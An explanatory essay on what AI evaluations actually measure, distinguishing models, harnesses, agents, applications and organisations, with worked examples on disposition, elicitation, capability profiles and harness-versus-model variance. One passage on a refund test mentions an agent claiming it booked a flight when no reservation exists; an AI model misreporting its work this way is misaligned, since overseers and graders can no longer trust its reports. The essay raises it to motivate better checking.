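# The unit of analysis for evaluating AI capability: model, application or organisation

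## What a unit of analysis is, and which units AI evaluation uses

A study's unit of analysis is what its conclusions are about, and its unit of observation is what someone ran or measured. Often they are the same, as when a nurse takes a patient's temperature and concludes something about that patient. When they differ, the conclusion also needs an argument for why a measurement of one bears on the other.

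AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence to find out what it can do and what follows from its use. The extra step comes up constantly in this work. "AI can handle customer complaints" may refer to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), a product that a company has built on the model, or a company whose staff and software deal with complaints together. The evidence usually comes from only one of these.

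### Pupils and schools

School league tables are a familiar example of the problem, because they judge schools by their pupils' exam results. From 1992 to 2016, the headline measure for secondary schools in England was the percentage of pupils who got at least five good grades in their GCSEs, the exams taken at sixteen. In *A review and evaluation of secondary school accountability in England*, Prior, Jerrim and colleagues (2021) restate the basic objection that this percentage depended more on whom a school admitted than on how well it taught, because pupils start secondary school with very different test results.

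In 2016 the government introduced another headline measure, Progress 8. Officials take each pupil's total score across eight subjects and subtract the average score of all pupils nationally who had similar test results at age eleven. The school's score is the average of these differences. The subtraction reflects a judgement about which part of the pupils' results the school should not get credit for.

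In *Should we adjust for pupil background in school value-added models?*, Leckie and Goldstein (2018) recalculated the scores of 3,098 schools from the records of about 500,000 pupils. They kept the government's method but also adjusted for seven background characteristics, including poverty, ethnicity and special educational needs. About 32% of schools moved to a different performance band, and the number below the government's minimum standard fell from 303 to 196, although no exam results had changed. The government argues that such an adjustment lowers expectations of disadvantaged pupils. Leckie and Goldstein reply that the same could be said of adjusting for earlier test results, which the government does. The two sides disagree about what a school is responsible for, so more exam data would not settle the dispute.

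Even with the right adjustment, a school is only one case, and its score can rest on few pupils. Prior and colleagues describe a Bristol school whose score, based on ten pupils, was −0.32 grades per subject, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.12 to 0.47, so it was not statistically distinguishable from an average school.

The fallacy of composition is assuming, without good reason, that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. The fallacy of division is the same mistake in the other direction, from the whole to the parts. Whether such an inference holds depends on the property and on how the parts fit together. A machine whose parts are all made of steel is itself made of steel, but a machine whose parts are all light may still be heavy.

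### The units, from weights to organisations

A model consists of an architecture, which specifies a calculation, and weights, which are the numbers in that calculation that training has adjusted. It turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs, which for a language model are the possible next small pieces of text. A model by itself does not look up an order or send an email.

A harness is the software that builds the model's context (the text the model receives), carries out the model's actions and controls when it stops. Many engineers call the same thing a "scaffold", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The broader sense of "harness" is more useful for evaluation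 because a test exercises both parts at once.

An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it act over many steps, so testing an agent means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic states explicitly. An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) contrast agents with spam filters and image classifiers, which map one input to one output. Each action an agent takes changes what it encounters next, so the paper defines an agent's behaviour as a pattern that arises between agent and environment.

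An application is the system a user interacts with, including the model and its harness, tools, data and interface. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on the GPT models.

An organisation consists of several actors, human or AI, with some shared purpose and with work, knowledge and authority divided among them. A thousand copies of a model answering a thousand unrelated questions do not form an organisation, because no copy depends on another. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about difficulty: many actors may need little coordination if their activities are largely independent. An AI organisation is one whose working members are AI agents with different roles.

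### Where the model ends

In practice, people use these terms much less consistently than the definitions above suggest. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which has changed its own wording. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment in which a system operates. By 2024 a single OECD document described models as representations, as core components of systems and as input-output functions in general.

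For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define the model narrowly, as the trained parameters and their architecture. They define the system as one or more models plus an interface to an environment and the configuration that connects the parts. A disputed element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system that consists of trained parameters. This includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a finished model. It excludes a system prompt's standing instructions, the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, and any database from which the system retrieves documents. Filters that screen inputs or outputs can be included or excluded, since some are trained networks and others are hand-written rules. The questions Sun and colleagues leave open include whether an agent's tools belong to the system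 and when a modified model becomes a new one.

Other writers define these units differently. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) distinguishes them by deployment. It defines a model as the components that exist independently of deployment, including datasets and code, and a system as a model situated in an application context. *What we talk about when we talk about AI evaluation*, a guide by the consultancy Nous Group, uses "AI system" to mean something larger than an application, including the people who use it and the data governance and risk processes around it. Two evaluations of an "AI system" may therefore assess quite different things.

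The labels on developers' documents do not resolve this. As Sun and colleagues recount, OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document covers product-level safety filtering. The boundary can also matter legally, as when a Shanghai court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app over how they had set up another company's model.

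A practical remedy is to describe in full what was tested. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call the subject of a capability claim the "evaluated subject". They propose that evaluators report its identity conditions, such as the version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and its operational context, which covers the access route, settings, tools and computing budget. A score reported this way applies to one configuration. Anyone who credits it to the model in general has to argue that other configurations would give a similar result.

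### One complaint, several units

An online retailer might first give its staff a model that drafts replies to complaints, then build a customer-service application on that model.

| Unit | In the example | The question at this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that produce a draft from the complaint and the refund policy | Is the draft correct and clear? |
| Harness | The software that supplies the order history and carries out refunds | With the same model, does this software get more cases right than another? |
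| Agent | The model in that harness, working through a case step by step | Does the right refund reach the customer's account? |
| Application | The chat service, with the company's data, its spending limits and a route to human staff | Do the customers who use it get the right result, and reliably? |
| Organisation | The company: support staff, warehouse, finance department and chat service | Do complaints get settled, how fast and at what cost? |

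A refund test sketched by Anthropic shows the difference between a good draft and a good result. Software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 dollars or less and sent a confirmation. It also checks that the records show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, while another model grades the tone. The records matter because an agent can write, for example, that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader who sees only the text would pass it.

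The gap between the application and the company is different, as an invented example shows. A company receives 1,000 complaints a month, and 400 of them concern lost parcels that only the courier can trace. The application has the data and authority to settle the other 600, and it settles 570. A flawless new model would settle 30 more, or 3% of all complaints. A better agreement with the courier might speed up 400 cases with no change to the model. If the company signed that agreement in the same month it upgraded the model, its overall figures would improve sharply, and a careless manager would attribute the improvement to the AI.

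The application's figures could even improve while the company's got worse, for example if the chat service closed conversations early and the same customers then telephoned. Both measurements would be accurate, but only the company's would show whether complaints were being settled.

### Three meanings of "organisation"

Writers on AI evaluation use the word "organisation" for three different things, and only two of them are units of analysis.

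"Organisation" can mean the setting in which someone tests an agent. Barres and colleagues describe a human resources employee who has to establish the service dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people's memories, and some of it is confidential and some contradictory. If an agent is tested in that employee's place, the conclusion is still about the agent. The organisation is part of the test conditions and the source of what Barres and colleagues call organisational difficulty.

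The unit of analysis can be a group of agents tested as a whole. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent at building and repairing software in a shared repository. The single agent had the highest rate of accepted patches (individual changes to the code), at 86%, against 81% for the team using Relic, the paper's system of shared working rules. But the single agent completed only 8% of the "contracts", bundles of related tests that the shared version of the software must pass in full, against the Relic team's 20%. The team used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process, so the comparison does not control for computation. Which of the two ranks higher depends on whether one counts accepted patches or completed contracts.

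"Organisation" can also mean a human firm or laboratory that uses AI, where AI is one input among many, alongside managers, customers and habits. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a firm that has only capability scores might presume productivity gains. It contrasts this with the experience of workers who juggled several AI-mediated tasks, took on wider jobs and found their work more intense and more fragmented. Firms are also harder to test than agents, because an evaluator can run an agent on the same task a hundred times but can't run a firm through the same year twice. Evidence about firms therefore has to come from comparing firms or periods that differ in more than their use of AI.

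### How unevenly evaluation covers the units

Nous Group reports that 57% of recent evaluation studies benchmarked model performance and 3% measured real-world impact. The figures come from *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers mostly at Cambridge that sorted more than 125 papers into six approaches. Benchmarking, which means giving systems a fixed set of tasks and comparing their scores, accounted for 72 papers, and real-world impact accounted for four. The other approaches, such as safety testing and tests that borrow from psychology, had between 10 and 18 papers each. A few papers counted under more than one approach.

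These percentages may not represent the whole field, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, mostly from the preceding five years, and did not try to list everything. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented, but searching for variety also tends to bring in rare kinds of study, so the true share of real-world work could be even lower than reported. They also left out research on how people react to AI systems.

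Burden and colleagues' categories also describe methods and purposes, not units. The benchmarks in the review test many kinds of systems and components, and "model performance" is the consultancy's own description of them. Burden and colleagues record the subject of each evaluation as a system, component or algorithm, with no option for an organisation. The real-world studies are not necessarily about organisations either. Of the two described as representative, one looked at how helpful people found language models for mathematics, and the other at how human reviewers rated research ideas from a model. The share of papers that measured an organisation may well be below 3%.

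Barres and colleagues more recently counted how many benchmarks cover the organisation as a setting. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, 118 (23%) claimed to include at least one of six features of organisational work, such as scattered information or authority that lies with someone else. As a result, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), people who must decide whether to adopt AI have little evidence of whether a tool will create value or merely shift burdens to another part of the workflow.

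Part of the reason is that benchmarks are more practical than trials with human participants. A benchmark holds the test conditions constant, and evaluators can repeat it cheaply whenever a new model appears. Human trials involve ethical constraints and logistical work, and Burden and colleagues observe that such research moves more slowly than AI does, so it is hard to produce timely findings about new systems.

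## The model as the unit of evaluation

A model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it. "This model can translate contracts" therefore means that the model would usually produce a good translation if someone gave it a contract and asked for one. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A model can have a capability while nobody is using it, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry.

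### Capability as a disposition

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's wording of the simplest account of dispositions, which says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response on receiving the stimulus. This condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. A dead wire would meet it if someone attached a device that made the wire conduct the moment a battery was connected, but the wire still would not be conductive. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it would survive a fall.

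Both failures have counterparts in AI testing. A model whose harness looks up the answer key will answer correctly without being able to solve the problem. A model trained to refuse chemistry questions may fail a chemistry exam it could have passed.

Evaluators can avoid some of this trouble by specifying which inputs count and what counts as success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a range of tasks and prompts. A model has the capability if its average performance across both is well above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. By this standard, the claim that a model "can translate contracts" is incomplete unless it specifies which contracts, with what instructions and how well.

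A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including randomness in generation, an ambiguous question and a fault in the software that reads the answer. It treats a capability as a stable pattern over many similar items.

### Scores and typical behaviour

A benchmark score is evidence of a capability, but it depends on the benchmark as well as the model. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report one mid-sized DeepSeek model's scores on four tests that supposedly all measure mathematical reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH, but the model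 did slightly worse on it because the questions also require scientific knowledge. Someone who saw only the GSM8K score would judge the model's reasoning very differently from someone who saw only the score on the harder OlymMATH.

The same researchers compared what the designers of 20 benchmarks said they were measuring with the abilities the questions require. None of the benchmarks both tested the intended abilities across a good range of difficulty and kept demands on other abilities low. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, largely measured whether a model could sort through the information in the question.

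Capability also differs from propensity, which is how a model typically behaves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth most on average, at 15 dollars. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the 10 dollars, even if both can do the arithmetic. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. The paper therefore models success with a curve that is high when the propensity lies within a certain interval and falls on both sides, instead of the usual curve that rises with ability.

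Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six model families in either direction and measured the effect. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits, and shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt. If a few lines of instructions can do that, typical behaviour is probably a property of the configuration at least as much as of the weights.

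### The measurement equation

In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a score is an inference about capability, and that evaluators rarely state the theory behind the inference. Most of them implicitly use classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people. It treats an observed score as true ability plus random error, where the error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. For AI systems Jo and Wilson propose something longer:

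φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, and the dots stand for further effects that nobody has listed yet. The table defines the other terms and gives invented values for two models, averaged over a benchmark and in percentage points.

| Term | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability at the questions themselves | 72 | 68 |
| s(x) | Effect of how the benchmark words and formats them | −6 | +2 |
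| r(h) | Effect of settings, such as the temperature | −2 | 0 |
| g(c) | Effect of context, such as the system prompt | +1 | +3 |
| ε | Random error | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| φ | Expected score | 65 | 73 |

Model A is better by 4 points, and the benchmark puts it 8 points behind.

A longer test would not correct the ranking. Random error is as likely to raise the result on a question as to lower it, so its effect on the average shrinks as the number of questions grows. The 95% confidence interval around B's 8-point lead is roughly ±6.4 points with 400 questions and ±0.6 with 40,000. But the settings and system prompt are the same for every question, so adding questions does not reduce their effect on the average, and the narrower interval makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

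Wording is a slightly different case, because it varies from one question to the next. Jo and Wilson assume that its effects would cancel over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. But a benchmark usually contains only one wording per question, and the same few people or the same software wrote all the wordings. If their style causes a model to get one question wrong, it will probably do the same on others.

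Evaluators cannot infer a model's ability from its score alone, because a result of 65% fits both an ability of 72 under unfavourable conditions and an ability of 60 under favourable ones. Rewording each question in many ways makes the wording effects more likely to cancel out, though the choice of rewordings is itself an assumption. Settings and context often have no natural range to average over. Jo and Wilson suggest an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks are structured, which influences they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

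The last item matters because different theories can give different results. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks with reworded prompts. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but item response theory, which gives more credit for success on harder questions, assigned it less ability on the task with easier questions.

Developers who use a benchmark only to choose between two versions of a model may reasonably find all this excessive. Jo and Wilson accept that such uses are legitimate, but they worry that someone will later quote the same score as evidence of general progress or safety.

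### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators spend on prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out the best a model can do. Suppose that a model fails most of a set of data-analysis tasks. An evaluator might proceed like this:

1. Read the failures, and separate wrong answers from refusals, misunderstood instructions and answers that the scoring software could not read.
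2. Rewrite the prompt to state the required format, and add a worked example or two.
3. Supply whatever the task presupposes. If a model misjudges the trend in a chart, it may have misread the axis. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's performance on a task as it stands, with the prerequisites correctly filled in, and with false ones.
4. Add tools and computation, for example by letting the model run code, reason for longer or make several attempts.
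5. Run the best set-up on fresh tasks, since the winner among many set-ups will partly have been lucky on the old ones.

An evaluator can also train the model further, but this changes the weights and so produces a different model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* classes a capability as latent if prompting or steering the existing model brings it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

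A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Let P(H, B) be the success rate of one fixed set of weights in harness H with budget B. The model's best success rate is the highest value of P over all the harnesses and budgets under consideration. Any test measures one of these values, and the highest cannot be below it. A measured rate of 30% therefore shows that the model can reach at least 30%. A rate of zero gives a lower bound of zero, which is no information about the best case. Carro and colleagues express the same point as a distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully showing it).

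A score can also overstate a model's capability. Guessing yields about 25% on a test with four options per question, and a model that saw the questions in training may remember the answers. A score is a lower bound on capability only once evaluators have accounted for luck, leaked answers and harnesses that solve the task for the model.

Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its success rate without any change to its weights. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt, and software can recognise a correct solution, as a proof checker can. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. If the software stops at the first success, it needs about 20 attempts per problem on average. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would report that the model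 nearly always fails.

Another model might always solve the same 5% of the problems and never solve the rest. It would also score 5% with one attempt, and still 5% with 100. The two models have the same single-attempt score, so that score doesn't show which of them would benefit from more attempts. The first model's advantage would also be much harder to use without a reliable checker, because someone would have to pick the right answer out of a hundred.

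For systems that vary how long they reason, Jo and Wilson propose recording the computation each question uses as a separate quantity. That amount depends on how much effort the question requires, how much computation the model tends to use, and outside factors such as the hardware.

No amount of elicitation proves that a model cannot do something. The evidence is stronger when skilled people have tried varied methods and larger budgets and the success rate has stopped rising. Even then, concluding that the model cannot do it means judging that untried methods would also fail, which is awkward for safety rules that depend on a model staying below a capability threshold.

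### Capability profiles

A percentage score is little help in predicting which new tasks a model will manage. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares it to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of attempts without knowing how high the bar was. If we know instead that the jumper can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

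Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") to measure how demanding a test question is. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, how unusual a question is, and how much work it involves. A written rubric describes each level from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of them.

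The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. At each level, they counted only questions whose other demands were no higher, to stop those demands from dominating. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The DeepSeek model mentioned above has a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while the harder OlymMATH questions demand 4 or 5 on some scales, so the model's ability profile accounts for both its high score on GSM8K and its low score on OlymMATH.

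Other methods infer the abilities from how scores vary across a group of models. In a 2026 explainer, the ADeLe Team points out that different studies of this kind have found one, two or three underlying abilities. These methods miss any ability that all current models have, or that none has, because it explains no differences among them. ADeLe's scales do not depend on which other models took the test.

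To test how well the scales predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model. It estimated the model's chance of success on a question using only the question's demand levels and a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. For comparison, they built predictors from the text of the questions, one by fine-tuning a language model and one from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages across models from the paper's 2025 preprint, weighted towards the more accurate models.

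| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar questions, but they outperform it as the questions get less familiar. The estimated probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method has "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. That figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is a different measure on an easier test.

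The results also differ between kinds of model, which the averages don't show. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was still 0.83, but for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Today's leading models also reason at length and are far more capable than o1, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for them. The battery has few questions at level 5 or above and few that require a model to act over many steps, so the ADeLe Team has called for new versions.

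Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to workplace activities in August 2026. They rated 19,535 benchmark questions on a different set of capabilities, which they merged into eight groups, and profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The profiles had similar shapes, with factual memory, language and social understanding at the top and reasoning about objects and actions near the bottom. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than the others in planning, with 4.25 on a logarithmic scale compared with 2.37 for the next best system. Separately, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the capabilities that each activity needs. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points.

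The employees' points show how much a capability matters to a job but not how much of it the job requires. Prunty and colleagues say that suitability scores only compare systems and are not probabilities of success. In their validation on 20 simulated agents with known capabilities, the method recovered the agents' relative strengths well (a correlation of 0.92), but they used the same assumptions to generate the data and to analyse it. They leave testing on real tasks to future work, so the scores may help a firm decide what to pilot but can't replace the pilot.

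### What model-level evidence supports

The main practical argument for testing models is that one model may underlie thousands of applications, many of which do not exist when it is released. A retailer choosing a model to draft replies to complaints can use model tests to compare candidates before building anything, whereas tests of finished products would come too late to inform the choice. A good estimate of a model's best performance is also an estimate of what later applications could draw on.

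People also commonly use model scores to track progress, but they often infer more than the evidence supports. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Statistical indexes do not remove this problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index by assuming an S-shaped curve between capability and score. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Another curve might fit the data equally well but give different units.

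The essay applies the same reasoning to "time horizons", which the evaluation organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. If capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress combined. On Epoch's index, progress looks much steadier. Both measures rank models in roughly the same order, so a claim that a new model is better is much safer than a claim that progress is accelerating.

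Model-level results also omit much of what determines whether AI is useful, including the quality of the company's data, what the software allows, whether users notice mistakes, and what each correct result costs. The harness alone can change a score considerably.

Some critics go further and object that a model does nothing by itself, so it has no performance of its own. The premise is correct, because even the simplest benchmark run needs a small harness, which is software that passes in the question, generates the answer piece by piece and decides when to stop. Evaluators therefore always observe a configuration of model and software.

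Capability can still be a property of the model. Chemists state the solubility of salt for a particular solvent and temperature, but they treat it as a property of the salt. Evaluators can likewise define a model's capability relative to a stated harness and budget, which is P(H, B) in the notation above. "The model can do X", with no conditions, then means that the model does X reliably with at least one reasonable harness and budget. A reasonable harness cannot contain the answer, for the same reason that the dead wire with its device does not count as conductive.

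This reply creates a problem when someone compares two models, because a harness may suit one better than the other. Evaluators can put both models in the same harness, or they can tune a harness for each with equal effort. Using the same harness shows what a company would get if it swapped one model for the other and changed nothing else. Tuning separately comes closer to showing what each model can do, and the two methods may rank the models differently.

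## The application as the unit of evaluation

Changing an application's harness can alter its results a great deal, even if the model stays the same. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a terminal. On its leaderboard, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% across nine harnesses. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares this spread to the difference between generations of models.

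Someone who buys a finished application can test it as it stands, without knowing how much each part contributes to the result. Those contributions matter to a developer choosing between paying for a better model and improving the software around it, known as the harness. They also matter to anyone who treats an agent's score as a measure of the model. Several recent studies have tried to measure them, and the main results seem to contradict each other. All of the studies tested models and harnesses on benchmark tasks, so they leave out a company's own data and customers who phrase requests badly or misread replies.

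### One turn of the loop

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures. C builds the context, U executes the model's action and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. The state s includes the history so far, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

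The sign "~" means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. Here c is the context, a is the model's action, o is the resulting observation, x is the task, and π is the model's distribution over responses. The model appears only in the second line. When the loop ends, the task's scoring rule gives the whole run a score between 0 and 1.

One of the paper's tasks concerns a hospital patient with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The agent has to decide which severity and risk scores to calculate, find the inputs in the patient's record and write the results to a file. A turn in the middle of this task might go as follows:

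1. C assembles the text that the model will see, including the clinician's request, descriptions of the database tools and the earlier steps. If the history has grown too long, C may include only a summary of it.
2. The model responds with a database query for the patient's latest blood results.
3. U runs the query, adds the result to the history and deducts the time and tokens used. If the query fails, U determines whether the harness tries again or shows the model an error message.
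4. T checks the new state. It ends the run if the model has declared the task finished or the time is up, and otherwise the next turn begins.

At each step, the harness can fail a task that the model could have completed. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses and found that the harnesses differed mostly in how often they produced an answer. On questions that every harness had answered, a model's scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points between harnesses, while the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points. With the model Qwen3.6, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks. On a different set of tasks, turning on a reminder about a missing answer file raised the same model's score in ZeroClaw from 42% to 51%.

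The researchers also built their own harness, in which they could switch off one feature at a time. When they switched off the summarising of old history, Qwen3.6's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. They had deliberately set this limit low. The five released harnesses had higher limits and summarised history in only 2–5% of runs, so summarising can explain little of the difference between them.

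Switching off the planning feature lowered the success rate of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 18 points on the same browser tasks, but left Qwen3.6's unchanged. A developer who tested only one of these models would have misjudged the feature's value for the other.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

This dependence of a harness's effect on the model is called interaction. To measure it, Wang and colleagues run every model in every harness several times and write each score as a sum:

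y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α is the model effect, the difference between the model's average over all harnesses and μ.
- β is the harness effect, the difference between the harness's average over all models and μ.
- γ is the interaction, which is whatever remains of a combination's average score after subtracting μ, α and β.
- ε is the difference between a single run and the average for that combination of model and harness.

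The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If every combination has the same number of runs, the total variance is exactly the sum of the variances of the last four terms, so each term has a definite share of the total.

A small experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this easy to work out by hand. It compares three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real open-source software. The minimal harness passes the model its full history and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries after failures. The full harness adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged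 over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The model effects are +0.06 for GLM-5.1, +0.89 for GPT-5.4 and −0.94 for Kimi K2.6. Their variance, the average of their squares, is 0.56 squared percentage points. The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06, and their variance is much larger, at 16.67.

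For the interaction, take GLM-5.1 in the full harness. The overall average plus the two effects predicts a score of 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is +2.28. The same calculation for every combination gives:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | −0.72 | −1.56 | +2.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.94 | −0.39 | −0.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.22 | +1.94 | −1.72 |

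The average of the nine squares is 1.81. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, so run-to-run variation adds only about 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues summarise their grid with two other quantities. Harness variance (HV) is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance (MV) is the variance across the models within one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction counts towards both, because replacing either part changes how well the two fit together:

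HV = 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48

MV = 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37

HV / MV = 7.8

This is the experiment's main result, but it does not show that about three quarters of MV is interaction. The variance of the harness averages alone is about 30 times that of the model averages.

### Why the rankings reverse

A harness that raised every model's score by ten points would leave their ranking unchanged, so the large harness effects cannot explain why the rankings differ between harnesses. Two models swap places only when the interaction between model and harness is larger than the difference between the models' average scores. GPT-5.4 scores 0.8 points higher than GLM-5.1 on average, but the full harness shifts the gap by 2.8 points in GLM-5.1's favour, so GLM-5.1 scores 2.0 points higher in that harness.

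A different model ranks first in each of the three harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count a reversal when two models change order between two harnesses. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses make nine comparisons. GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal and improved harnesses but loses in the full one, so their order changes in two of their three comparisons. The other two pairs of models also reverse twice each, which makes six reversals out of nine.

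Six is the largest possible number of reversals. With three harnesses, two models either keep the same order in all three or swap places in one, which produces two reversals. The count is also fragile, because Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by half a point, or one task over two runs of 100 tasks. If GPT-5.4 had solved two more tasks there, the count would have dropped to four.

### Why other studies find that the model matters more

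*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a general-purpose harness, Terminus-2, and in its maker's own harness (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). The paper estimated the effect of each model and harness on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusting for the difficulty of the benchmarks. The best and worst models were 0.451 apart and the best and worst harnesses 0.087, so the range for models was 5.2 times the range for harnesses. In the grid above, the harness averages span 10.0 points and the model averages 1.8, so the range for harnesses is about 5.6 times the range for models.

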